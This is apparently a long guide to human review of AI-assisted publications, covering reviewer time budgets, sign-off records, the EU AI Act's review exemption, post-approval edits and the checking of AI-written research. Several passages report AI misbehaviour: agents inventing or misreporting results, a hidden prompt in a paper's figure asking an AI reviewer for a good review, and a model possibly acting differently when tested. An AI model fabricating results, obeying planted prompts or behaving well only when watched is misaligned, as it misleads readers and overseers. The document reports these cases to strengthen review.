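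IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reports a later estimate by the same researchers that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. Publishers should be wary of copying the Patent Office's schedule by giving the most experienced editor the shortest slots, because the examiners' extra experience did not make up for the hours they lost.

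### Time pressure with AI advice

The patent study covers years before chatbots. Several experiments have since tested whether people in a hurry rely more on AI, with mixed results.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers to choose medicines for sick aliens, a logic puzzle with all the rules on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time. In one experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with countdown timers. When the advice appeared alongside the puzzle, people averaged 76 seconds per puzzle without timers and 41 with them, and the share of wrong or second-best advice they followed rose from 41% to 59%. Among people who had to answer before seeing the advice, that share rose less, from 36% to 44%.

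The timers hardly affected overall accuracy when people had the AI's advice, because the advice was often right. Without AI, accuracy fell from 66% to 51% under the timer. An AI can therefore help someone in a hurry, but this is little reassurance for a review gate, where the reviewer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks with and without timers. They followed bad advice more often with timers, but the difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that people kept hurrying after the timer was gone. If editors do the same, they may still rush their checks on a quiet afternoon after a busy week.

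The 28 pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also gave the AI's estimates more weight when time was short. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The researchers note that earlier studies disagree, with some finding that people rely on automation less when rushed.

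Extra time doesn't always help. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending a decision on a civic question. With 10 minutes, people who could use a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began on their own. With 30 minutes, those who began on their own did better. The additional 20 minutes helped them a great deal but barely helped those who had the chatbot from the start.

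Writing an essay is different from finding errors, but the result suggests that doubling the review time could achieve little if reviewers spend the extra minutes rereading the draft. They should spend that time on the sources before they read the draft.

Whether reviewers have a stake in accuracy also matters. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people were more likely to override wrong AI advice when they could earn money for correct answers, but they were still less willing than people without AI to admit that they didn't know. Reviewers with a stake in accuracy may therefore use their time better, but they will still be tempted to mark a claim "supported" when they should mark it "could not check".

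### Scroll's limit on review

Scroll, an Indian news site, has limited how much AI-assisted output its staff must review. Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, based on conversations with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics, attributes the limit to fatigue. Sannuta Raghu, Scroll's head of AI product, said staff now go over text with a "fine-tooth comb" when they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing it.

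Her explanation suggests that AI can make review more work even if a draft is no worse than a human one. An editor who knows a reporter's habits can reasonably check some passages less closely, but has no such history with a chatbot and has to suspect all of its text. The extra work also tends to fall on people who were already busy. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, described having to ask overloaded middle managers to take on AI governance as well.

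The Reuters Institute does not give the size of Scroll's limit or any evidence on whether the limit has reduced errors. A limit is a sound idea, but it is better to set it in minutes, using a budget like the one above, than in drafts. Three drafts a day would be comfortable for short notices with five claims each and impossible for investigations with 200. The flood-wall reviewer's limit would be 300 minutes of checking a day, however many drafts that covers.

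Raghu has also been working on the time it takes to check each claim. Her "News Atom" labels each sentence of a news story with information about where it came from. If the labels are accurate, a reviewer can find a sentence's source faster, which is the saving that matters most in Lijo's formula.

### When there are more drafts than hours

Naito (2026) states in *Flow-by-Flow* that, to avoid overload, the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Twelve flood-wall drafts need 996 minutes of review, but one reviewer has 300. The publisher can respond in four main ways.

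| Response | What happens to the twelve drafts | What nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Publish less | Three go out and nine wait, or never run | None of the 120 claims published |
| Add three reviewers | All twelve go out | None of the 480 claims, if the new reviewers are as fast |
| Rank claims by harm | All twelve go out, with about nine claims checked in each | About 372 claims that seemed less harmful |
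| Check a random sample | All twelve go out, with about ten claims checked in each | About 360 claims, some of them very harmful |

**Publishing less** is the safest choice and the easiest to carry out, because the publisher decides how many drafts to commission. But nine articles go unpublished, and readers may have needed some of them. Holding them until tomorrow doesn't help if another twelve arrive then. The publisher can also shorten articles. Cutting six minor claims from each flood-wall draft would save nine minutes of checking, and the reviewer could then check a fourth draft.

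**Adding reviewers** lets the newsroom keep publishing as many articles, but four people have to do what one did before, and their pay may wipe out whatever the chatbot saved. New reviewers will probably be slower at first and miss errors that a specialist would notice. If output keeps growing, hiring only postpones the problem. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. That figure comes from a theoretical model with assumed growth rates, built for institutions such as patent offices and scientific journals, which can't control how much people send them. Even so, some have begun to impose limits. Naito reports that arXiv, a site where scientists share papers, restricted each submitter to two a month in 2026. A newsroom has far more control over its intake, so it has less excuse for taking on more than its staff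 can review.

**Ranking claims by harm** makes sense when the articles have to run. The reviewer estimates how much damage each claim would do if it were false and checks the most damaging first. In the flood-wall draft, those would include the quotation from the chief engineer (claim 4), the number of poor walls (11), the cause of the failures (19), the landowners' legal duty (27) and the accusation that the ministry held the report back (33). Checking all five takes nine and a half minutes, which leaves ten and a half for three more figures and one other claim.

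But ranking claims by harm leaves the same kinds of dull claim unchecked every day, and some of them may be false. Peter Vandermeersch's invented line about "immersive understanding" accused nobody, so a reviewer ranking by harm might never have reached it. Quotations from real people should therefore go near the top even when they seem harmless. With only 20 minutes, the flood-wall reviewer would then have to skip some figures to check the other five quotations.

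**Checking a random sample** gives every claim the same chance of being checked, so writers can't predict which ones will be. At about two minutes per claim, a reviewer can check ten of the 40 in 20 minutes. If four are bad, the reviewer has a 70% chance of catching at least one, but on average will find only one of the four. If only one is bad, the reviewer will miss it three times out of four. Sampling can therefore show that a draft is unreliable, but it usually leaves most of the errors in place. If a claim fails, the draft should not be published until somebody has checked all of it.

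Checking the claims that seem most doubtful can find more errors than checking claims at random. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors when it could look up only one of the nine figures, about twice what random choice would have caught. With three lookups it caught 48%, and with nine it caught them all. But the publisher can't use a sample chosen this way to estimate how common errors are, because it favours doubtful claims.

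Lijo shows how much evidence a publisher would need from sampling before it could stop checking drafts. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, the break-even rate in the example above, a publisher would have to check 352 drafts in full and find no errors. At three drafts a day, this would take about 117 working days, and a change of AI model or subject would make the earlier results much less useful. Getting enough evidence is possible for simple work with a higher break-even rate. In Lijo's experiment, the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which was enough to justify skipping review at the costs Lijo had set. But those briefs contained only nine figures each, all taken from standard financial filings.

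If a publisher can't reduce its output at once, it can combine ranking with sampling. The reviewer checks the seven most harmful claims in each draft, then two chosen at random from the rest. At twelve drafts a day, this produces 120 randomly chosen claims over a five-day week. If 12 of them are bad, about 10% of the lower-ranked claims are probably bad, and the publisher is letting through about 37 bad claims a day.

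## Signing off: authority, records and changes after approval

A sign-off is a recorded decision by a named person to take responsibility for a specific version of a text. It means very little if that person could not have refused. For example, a reviewer who has checked only nine of a draft's 40 claims by the deadline must be able to stop publication, because otherwise whoever set the deadline has already made the decision.

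### What the reviewer must be able to do

The reviewer should be able to approve a draft, correct it, send it back to the writer or stop publication without asking permission.

The flood-wall instruction tells the reviewer to leave rewording to the writer, because if the reviewer rewrites a claim, nobody has checked the new wording. But if the writer is unavailable when the reviewer notices that 1,240 has become 1,420, the reviewer should fix the number and a second person should check it against the ministry's table.

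Managers can unintentionally take away a reviewer's power to stop publication. A reviewer who has to phone the news editor before holding an article can only ask for a delay, and one whose boss counts how many articles they clear each week will learn not to hold any. A tired reviewer will also approve an article if approving takes one click and holding takes a written explanation. The publisher should ask for the same short record in both cases, and should not penalise reviewers for any delay they can trace to a particular claim.

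An editor-in-chief will usually want to make the final decision, and may be legally responsible for what is published. The gate can still work if the editor overrules the reviewer in writing, lists the disputed claims and signs in the reviewer's place. The editor can publish a false claim this way, but can't later tell readers that the reviewer approved it.

### When silence counts as approval

Under a default of "approved unless someone objects", drafts can be published and recorded as approved without anyone reading them. Suppose twelve flood-wall drafts arrive in the morning and go out automatically at six, and the reviewer has time to check three. The other nine go out unread, but the system marks all twelve as approved. If the default is to hold drafts until a reviewer approves them, the reviewer does the same work, but three articles go out and nine wait. The patent examiners who granted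 more patents when they had less time were also working under a default of approval.

A deadline can have the same effect without any automatic rule. If the page goes to the printer at six and the only alternative is a blank space, the reviewer can object in theory, but everyone will expect them not to. The newsroom can avoid this by keeping a replacement article ready or by agreeing in advance to cut unchecked claims. A reviewer who has checked 31 of the 40 claims by six could then approve a shorter version with only those 31, after rereading it to make sure the cuts haven't changed the meaning of the rest.

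Holding unapproved text by default is harder to defend when the text is urgent. A weather service that drafts storm warnings with AI can't leave one in a queue because the reviewer is away. An overdue warning should go to a second reviewer instead of straight to the public. The service can also approve the standard wording in advance, so that reviewers only have to check the place, time and wind speed.

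### The EU's test for human review

Publishers anywhere can compare their own gates with Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The article requires organisations to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can leave the label off if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

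The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give examples of texts that need a label without such review, including an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision and AI-altered investor information on a listed company's website. AI-written fantasy novels and most advertising fall outside the rule, but an explainer on flood walls clearly falls within it. The publisher, not the individual journalist, is responsible for complying, and the rule also covers publishers outside the EU that expect people there to read the text. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower).

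Article 50(4) penalises publishers for omitting a required label, not for publishing false claims. A publisher that rubber-stamps its reviews can therefore comply by labelling everything, without building a working gate. The article is still useful here because the Commission had to explain what a real review involves, which it does in paragraphs 133 to 138.

| Paragraph | The Commission's position | What it means for the flood-wall explainer |
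|---|---|---|
| 133 | The text needs both review (or editorial control) and someone with editorial responsibility | A careful review is not enough if nobody answers for the article |
| 134 | In human review, one or more people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance and check the facts. In editorial control, a responsible editor has authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds | Someone must check the claims, not just the prose |
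| 135 | Spell-checking, the mere existence of a policy, automated review and cursory approval do not count | Software checks cannot replace the reviewer |
| 136 | Substantive changes by AI after sign-off end the exemption | A chatbot must not rework the approved text unless someone reviews it again |
| 137 | Following a recognised code of practice can help to show compliance | Optional |
| 138 | A person or organisation must hold ultimate legal responsibility, with contact details that readers can easily find | The publisher names itself in its legal notice |

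Fact-checking is a "minimum requirement" of human review, so reading only for grammar or flow is not enough, however attentive the editor is. In one of the Commission's examples of failure, a second AI reviews and edits a set of AI-written articles, and then a person gives them a superficial grammar check.

Requiring relevant knowledge could disqualify an independent generalist who knows nothing about flood walls. But the Commission allows "one or more" reviewers, so an engineer can check the technical claims and the record can name both reviewers.

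Only the definition of editorial control includes authority to reject the text. A publisher that relies on human review instead could apparently use a knowledgeable reviewer who has no power to stop publication. A review gate should have a reviewer who examines the facts and can block the text.

The standard is looser than a good gate in other ways. The Commission doesn't say how many claims a reviewer must check or how long to spend on them, and it doesn't bar the person who prompted the chatbot from being the reviewer. It calls for fact-checking but doesn't require the reviewer to open primary sources, so a publisher might argue that comparing the draft with a chatbot's summary was enough. Media companies may rely on their existing editorial processes, and it is unclear what happens if those processes amount to the cursory approval that paragraph 135 excludes. The guidelines are not binding,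 and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

The guidelines themselves went through approval in stages. On 20 July 2026 the European Commission approved only the content of a draft. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once every translation was ready. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, offers the text in 23 languages. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by an American law firm, reports that the guidelines appeared on 12 November in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its legal acts, so the Commission had almost certainly adopted them by then. The passages it quotes on fact-checking, editorial policies and cursory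 approval match the July wording.

### Whether to keep proof of each review

A regulator can't tell from a finished article whether anyone reviewed it. Two versions of the Code of Practice differ on this issue. The Code is a voluntary document that experts wrote to help companies show that they follow the labelling rules.

The first draft, from December 2025, would have required publishers that relied on the exemption to log the human reviewer and the date of approval, according to Cooley's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025), a law firm's summary. The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) requires less. Media companies that already follow editorial standards and media regulation can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that identifies who holds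 editorial responsibility and describes their review measures and staff. They may record more, but they don't have to document individual reviews.

Two clauses in the final Code suggest arguments against compulsory records. One protects media freedom, editorial independence and journalists' sources. A log of who approved a critical article and which documents they opened would be very useful to a government trying to find a leak. The other makes the required policies proportionate to an organisation's size and resources. If a small website publishes 50 short AI summaries a day and each log takes three minutes, logging takes two and a half hours a day. A log with only a name and a date would be weak evidence of review, because someone could fill it in without reading the article.

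The final Code gives media companies a separate route, which weakens the press-freedom argument. The signatories that must write a policy will include businesses publishing sustainability reports, and these businesses seldom have whistleblowers to protect. But the signatories may also include campaign groups and research centres that do.

Records of individual reviews matter because a working gate and a rubber stamp can have identical policies. A company can employ three reviewers and give them a checklist without knowing whether any of them read a particular article. The Commission does not accept an editorial policy alone as review, yet the documentation in the Code consists largely of a policy. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain about a particular article, and an editor who is asked about it months later will probably remember very little of what they checked.

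Signing the Code doesn't remove this problem. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* reports that the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July, but noted that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. More than 180 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to Seyfarth's *EU AI Act Transparency Enforcement Starts This Sunday* (2026). Because the Code also covers AI developers, that total doesn't show how many publishers signed. Organisations that don't sign should expect more questions from regulators about their compliance. Jones Walker expects that regulators may eventually examine the governance behind labels as well as the labels themselves.

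A publisher should keep a record of each review for its own use, even though the Code does not require one. Most objections to keeping one concern what outsiders could do with it or how long it takes to write. Keeping the record private and using codes instead of confidential sources' names reduces the risk of misuse, though a court might still order the publisher to hand it over. The record for a short notice with five claims needs only a line or two.

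### A short sign-off record

Suppose the writer of the flood-wall explainer rewords claims 11 and 19 as the reviewer asked and cuts claim 33. The reviewer checks the new wording and signs off version 4.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version approved | Flood-wall explainer, version 4, including headline and captions |
| Claims checked | 39 of 39. Claims 11 and 19 checked again after rewording |
| Sources opened | Ministry's report and recording, both obtained from the ministry. Flood Walls Act, section 12(1). All other records in the source file |
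| Claims left unchecked | None |
| Changes demanded | 11: add the exclusion of private land. 19: remove "caused". 33: cut |
| Name and time | J. Hale. Started 14:10, approved 16:15 |

The reviewer has already written a finding for every claim, so filling this in should take a few minutes. The source file and the findings stay attached to the record for anyone who wants the detail.

"Claims left unchecked" is the field most likely to change what people do. When a reviewer has twelve drafts in a day, an accurate entry might list 31 claim numbers. An editor who sees that list before publication has to decide whether to cut those claims, find another reviewer or accept the risk in their own name. Without the field, the article's approval would look just like the one above.

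"Sources opened" should include only records that the reviewer personally looked at. The start time is also useful, because nobody can check 39 claims in the four minutes between receiving a draft and approving it. A long gap doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the claims, since they may have been doing something else.

Reviewers can lie on a form like this, but one who hasn't opened the ministry's report would have to state in writing that they had, which is harder to do absent-mindedly than clicking "approve". The publisher can also compare the records with the errors it later finds when it tests the gate.

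### A five-point scale for review

Some publishers may prefer a grade to a form, especially for telling readers how much review a text has had. In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026), Xexéo, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, grades review from E0 to E4. The last column below compares his levels with the Commission's guidelines and assumes that somebody holds editorial responsibility.

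| Level | Review of the text | Would it meet the Commission's test? |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | None | No |
| E1 | Automated tools only | No |
| E2 | A person reviews selected parts or aspects | Not if they skip the facts. Unclear if they check only some of them |
| E3 | A person reviews all of it | Only if they check the facts |
| E4 | Several stages, or independent validation | Only if somebody checks the facts |

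The scale measures how much of a text people reviewed and how many stages the review had, but not what they compared the text with. Proofreading every word for spelling could justify an E3. Rosenbaum's book went through five editorial rounds and might well have earned an E4, because Xexéo counts documented editorial stages as one form of validation.

The scale still has some advantages over the record. A reader can take in a grade at a glance, and a publisher can grade each paragraph separately. If an editor checked only the legal part of an explainer, the publisher could grade that part E3 and leave the rest at E1.

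Xexéo uses a separate scale, T0 to T4, for whether anyone could reconstruct how the text was produced from prompts, logs and earlier drafts. He notes that a text can have full human review and no surviving logs. His own article gets E3 and T2, which means full human review but only a partial trail. He also warns that extra categories can tire the people who fill them in and make their judgements look more precise than they are. A publisher that likes the grades could print them for readers and keep the sign-off record as evidence, since without it a printed E3 is only the publisher's word that somebody reviewed the text.

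### Changes after approval

An approval covers one version of a text, and editors often keep working after it. They shorten a paragraph to fit the page, write a better headline or ask a chatbot to make the whole thing tighter. The procedure for handling such changes is simple:

1. Lock the approved version. Software can compute a fingerprint of the text, a short code that is almost certain to change if anyone alters even one character. The publishing system then refuses any text whose fingerprint doesn't match the sign-off.
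2. If somebody makes a change, show the reviewer every difference between the new version and the approved one, including deletions.
3. Compare each changed claim with its source again, and reread the unchanged claims around it.
4. Record a new sign-off for the new version, and keep the old version and its record.

Suppose an editor asks a chatbot to cut the approved explainer from 1,200 words to 900. The comparison might include these rows:

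| Claim | Version 4, approved | Version 5, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The ministry rated 1,240 of 8,300 flood walls as poor, **not counting walls on private land**. | The ministry rated 1,240 of 8,300 flood walls as poor. |
| 19 | Of the 62 walls that failed last winter, 41 **had missed** at least one inspection. | Missed inspections **caused** 41 of last winter's 62 wall failures. |
| 27 | Landowners must repair flood walls on their land. | Landowners must repair flood walls on their land. |

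The chatbot has undone both of the reviewer's corrections. The numbers are still right, so a software check of them would find nothing wrong, and the new sentences are shorter and arguably read better. Claim 27 hasn't changed, but with the exclusion gone from claim 11, readers will again assume that the ministry counted the landowners' walls. A reviewer who looked only at the highlighted words would miss that. Rosenbaum suspects that late polishing like this also made some of his correct quotations false.

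Under paragraph 136 of the guidelines, the shortened version would lose its exemption from labelling. A fresh review should restore the exemption, since a person would have examined the new text, although the European Commission does not say so explicitly. The paragraph applies only to changes made by AI. A review gate should also cover changes made by people, because a human editor in a hurry can just as easily turn "had missed" into "caused".

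Locking every character means that even a comma fix goes back to the reviewer, who can clear it in seconds by looking at the comparison and noting that no claim has changed. The person who made the change should not make that decision, because they may sincerely regard a word like "caused" as a matter of style.

The comparison stops being useful when a chatbot has rewritten nearly every sentence, because nearly everything is marked as changed. The publisher should treat that text as a new draft. On the time budget used earlier, rechecking two claims takes about five minutes, while rechecking all 39 takes more than 80. It therefore takes much less time to finish the AI polishing before the review starts and allow only small edits by hand afterwards.

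Texts made from an approved article need their own check. "Neglect blamed for flood wall failures" would be a new claim even if it appeared only in a phone alert. AI-written summaries and translations can also add or omit information, and the Commission treats them as texts that need either human review or a label. The article's source file will usually cover them, so checking them adds little work.

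Corrections and other changes after publication should follow the same steps. An editor who has just had an angry call from the ministry is under more time pressure than anyone was before publication, and a rushed correction can replace one false figure with another. The publisher can take down a misleading article, or remove the disputed claim, while the reviewer rechecks the source. Software should also periodically compare the live page with the last approved version to detect changes that bypassed the gate.

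## Reviewing AI-assisted research papers and AI company reports

A research paper is harder to review than the flood-wall explainer because its main claims are usually results the authors produced themselves. The primary source is therefore the data, the code, the logs (automatic records of what a program did) or the proof. The manuscript only describes these, and it can read just as well if the experiment went differently or never took place.

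Suppose researchers take the ministry's records for all 8,300 flood walls and have a chatbot write the analysis code. They report that walls with a missed inspection were more than eight times as likely to fail. Of the 62 failed walls, 41 had missed an inspection, and the code counted 1,500 such walls among the 8,238 that survived. The failure rates are 41 in 1,541 for walls with a missed inspection and 21 in 6,759 for the rest, a ratio of 8.6. But the inspection column was blank for 3,000 of the surviving walls, and the code treated every blank as a completed inspection. Excluding those walls lowers the ratio to 4.8, and if they had all missed an inspection, it would be 1.6. A reviewer could find this problem in minutes with the data and code, but not from the manuscript alone unless the researchers had mentioned the blanks.

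### What to send the reviewer, and what to rerun

The source file for a research paper should include the following:

| Material | What the reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Raw data, including anything the authors excluded | Whether the exclusions or gaps change the result |
| Code, with the versions of all software and AI models | Whether the method in the paper is the one that ran |
| Dated logs, including failed and abandoned runs | Whether the experiment happened, and how many attempts came before the reported one |
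| Any plan written before the experiment | Whether the authors changed the question after seeing the results |
| Prompts and the AI's working records | Which decisions the AI made |
| A list linking each number in the paper to the file and command that produce it | Where to look first |

The reviewer should first rerun the calculation behind the paper's main conclusion, especially if several other results build on it. If the full experiment took hundreds of hours of computing, the reviewer can instead recompute the main number from saved outputs and repeat one small part from scratch.

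Getting the same number again doesn't show that the code is right, since the flood-wall program would return 8.6 every time. The reviewer should also pick ten walls at random from the raw data and follow each one through the code by hand. With 3,000 blanks among 8,300 walls, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of the ten will expose the problem.

A journal that requires access to the data before accepting a paper will find out before publication if an author refuses to share it. The Retraction Watch page that carries *‘Give this paper a good review’* also covers an April 2026 psychology paper on AI and confidence at work, supposedly based on a survey of 1,923 adults. The journal retracted it after its only author, the head of an AI company, would not share the data with the editors. One error was visible in the paper itself, where Sandra Grinschgl, a researcher at the University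 of Bern, noticed that the bars in a chart did not match their labels. By then the journal's publisher had promoted the paper in a press release.

### Two AI-written papers and the people who knew the answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues describe an unusually demanding review. They gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model, and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading AI conference.

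One question was whether changing a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could control its personality traits. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and did nearly all the engineering without help, although the researchers had to fix a software bug. The original authors rejected both papers, giving the first a score of 2 out of 6 and the second a 1.

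The authors reviewed the finished papers, while Kirgis and colleagues also reviewed the logs and code. The table shows where each main fault was visible.

| Paper | Fault | Visible in the paper alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | The agent seemed to have hand-picked five traits, and the results did not extend to ten | Yes |
| Traits | It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words | Yes |
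| Alarm | It tried a few signals from inside the model, then concluded that none could work | Yes |
| Alarm | The main text and the appendix described different methods | Yes, but only the code shows which one ran |
| Alarm | The recommended method largely repeated earlier work | Only to someone who knows that work |
| Alarm | It rebuilt a rival method whose code was public | Yes, but someone must run the original to know if this mattered |
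| Traits | It stopped exploring ideas after five of the 42 hours it had planned | No, only in the logs |
| Both runs | Assistant agents invented or misreported results five times | No, only in the logs |

The most damaging faults in the papers were visible in the manuscripts, which is somewhat encouraging for reviewers who receive nothing else. But these two reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary conference reviewers have a few hours, and NeurIPS tells them to examine the core arguments without verifying every line.

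The visible faults were also faults of reasoning, so if an agent had invented an experiment and reasoned well from it, the manuscript might have passed. Kirgis and colleagues needed the logs to establish that the main agent had caught all five of its assistants' false results before the final drafts, and that there was no sign of either agent hiding or misrepresenting its experiments.

The agents also had AI reviewers. One saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but it listed the serious ones among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

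A paper can also contain instructions aimed at an AI reviewer. Retraction Watch reports that a figure in a published biomechanics paper contained a prompt asking for a good review, hidden in tiny text that matched the colour of the graph. A person who uploaded the file to a chatbot for an opinion would probably not have seen the prompt.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this. A repeat of the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but the researchers had not yet tested Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5.

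### References to papers that do not exist

Software can catch most invented references before a person reads the manuscript, yet many still reach publication. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to Retraction Watch. They found that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023.

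Dougherty and Kiesler (2026), in *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, cite a second analysis, which found about 147,000 invented citations from 2025 across four large collections of papers, including arXiv. Neither figure measures how many invented references got into papers accepted at the major AI conferences, because both cover much more than AI and the second includes papers that no journal or conference had accepted. There is little evidence on those conferences. Dougherty and Kiesler, who have chaired a computing education conference, say research on its recent proceedings is still under way.

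They are developing software to check references in submitted papers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the proceedings of many computing conferences, no longer requires authors to disclose that AI helped with the writing, but they must describe in detail any use of AI in the research itself. This distinction is sensible because reviewers need to know if an AI chose the data. The policy also puts more emphasis on authors' responsibility for correctness, but neither that nor arXiv's limit on monthly submissions makes anyone look up a reference.

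Editors who run review gates can also publish faulty references in their own work. In May 2026, the two editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* and their deputy published an editorial in the journal. According to Retraction Watch, at least nine of its 31 references cited articles that did not exist or gave the wrong journal or authors. The publisher retracted the editorial in November.

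### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results are formally proved in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

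A successful check in Lean shows that the formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, and does so far more reliably than a tired human referee. The reviewer still has to make sure that nobody has added a convenient assumption or left a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

The reviewer must also decide whether the formal statement means the same as the claim in the text. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because they don't include negative numbers. A theorem that uses this subtraction can be formally correct and still differ from what a mathematician would understand by the same formula. Someone who knows both the subject and Lean has to compare the two statements line by line, including every definition. A formalisation also can't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical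 proofs* (2026) notes.

The text and code of a proof may not match, as with OpenAI's earlier proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the computer has checked a different proof from the one in the paper.

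It is unclear who read the manuscripts that had no formal proof, or what they checked. Infobae reports that OpenAI called the collection "raw research data" and warned that some unformalised results could contain errors. A person edited the write-up of one prominent result, though the edits were for readability. OpenAI also consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

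Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts a day after their release. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. A reviewer who started with the result the others depended on would have had the best chance of stopping all three. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements.

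Accounts differ on who found the sign error. In November Infobae credited outside experts, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the flaws in an internal audit. If OpenAI is right, running the same audit a week earlier would have caught them before publication.

The three withdrawals out of 722 include only errors that somebody had found, so the true error rate may be higher than 0.4%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which matter for judging the rest. If the model solved 350 of the 4,000 problems and produced a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the others, about 37 of its 387 apparent solutions, or nearly one in ten, would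 be wrong.

If each family has one main result, about 216 main results have no formal proof, and checking them at a week each would take one expert more than four years. Some of the writing will slow the work further. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Infobae reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. That would have been a workable gate, although people would still have had to compare each formal statement with the text.

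OpenAI does keep earlier versions public when it corrects a manuscript, so readers can see what changed. It was more cautious with a later result, a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It announced the proof on 26 October but withheld the 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, Hindustan Times reports. This resembles a review gate for the proof, but OpenAI had already announced the result, and outsiders can't check it until the proof is released.

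### Outside reviews of AI companies' risk reports

AI companies also publish reports on how dangerous their own models are. These reports are based on internal test results and logs that outsiders normally can't see, so a company sometimes shows them to an outside reviewer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done several such reviews, under terms that differed considerably from one to the next.

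METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Several companies took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and supplied information about themselves.

| | Anthropic's sabotage report | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | The unredacted report and other material | Non-public information from the companies |
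| What companies could withhold from readers | The passages they redacted from the public version | Any non-public information about themselves |
| Time | Nine days from receiving the reviewed version to publication | Unclear |
| Published disagreement | Yes. METR questioned some of the reasoning and whether the safety tests were sensitive enough | METR could publish its own conclusions, but companies could remove details that supported them |

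METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was that the model may have noticed when it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour in the tests less reassuring. An outsider who had read only the public report could have raised this concern, but would have had less evidence to judge it.

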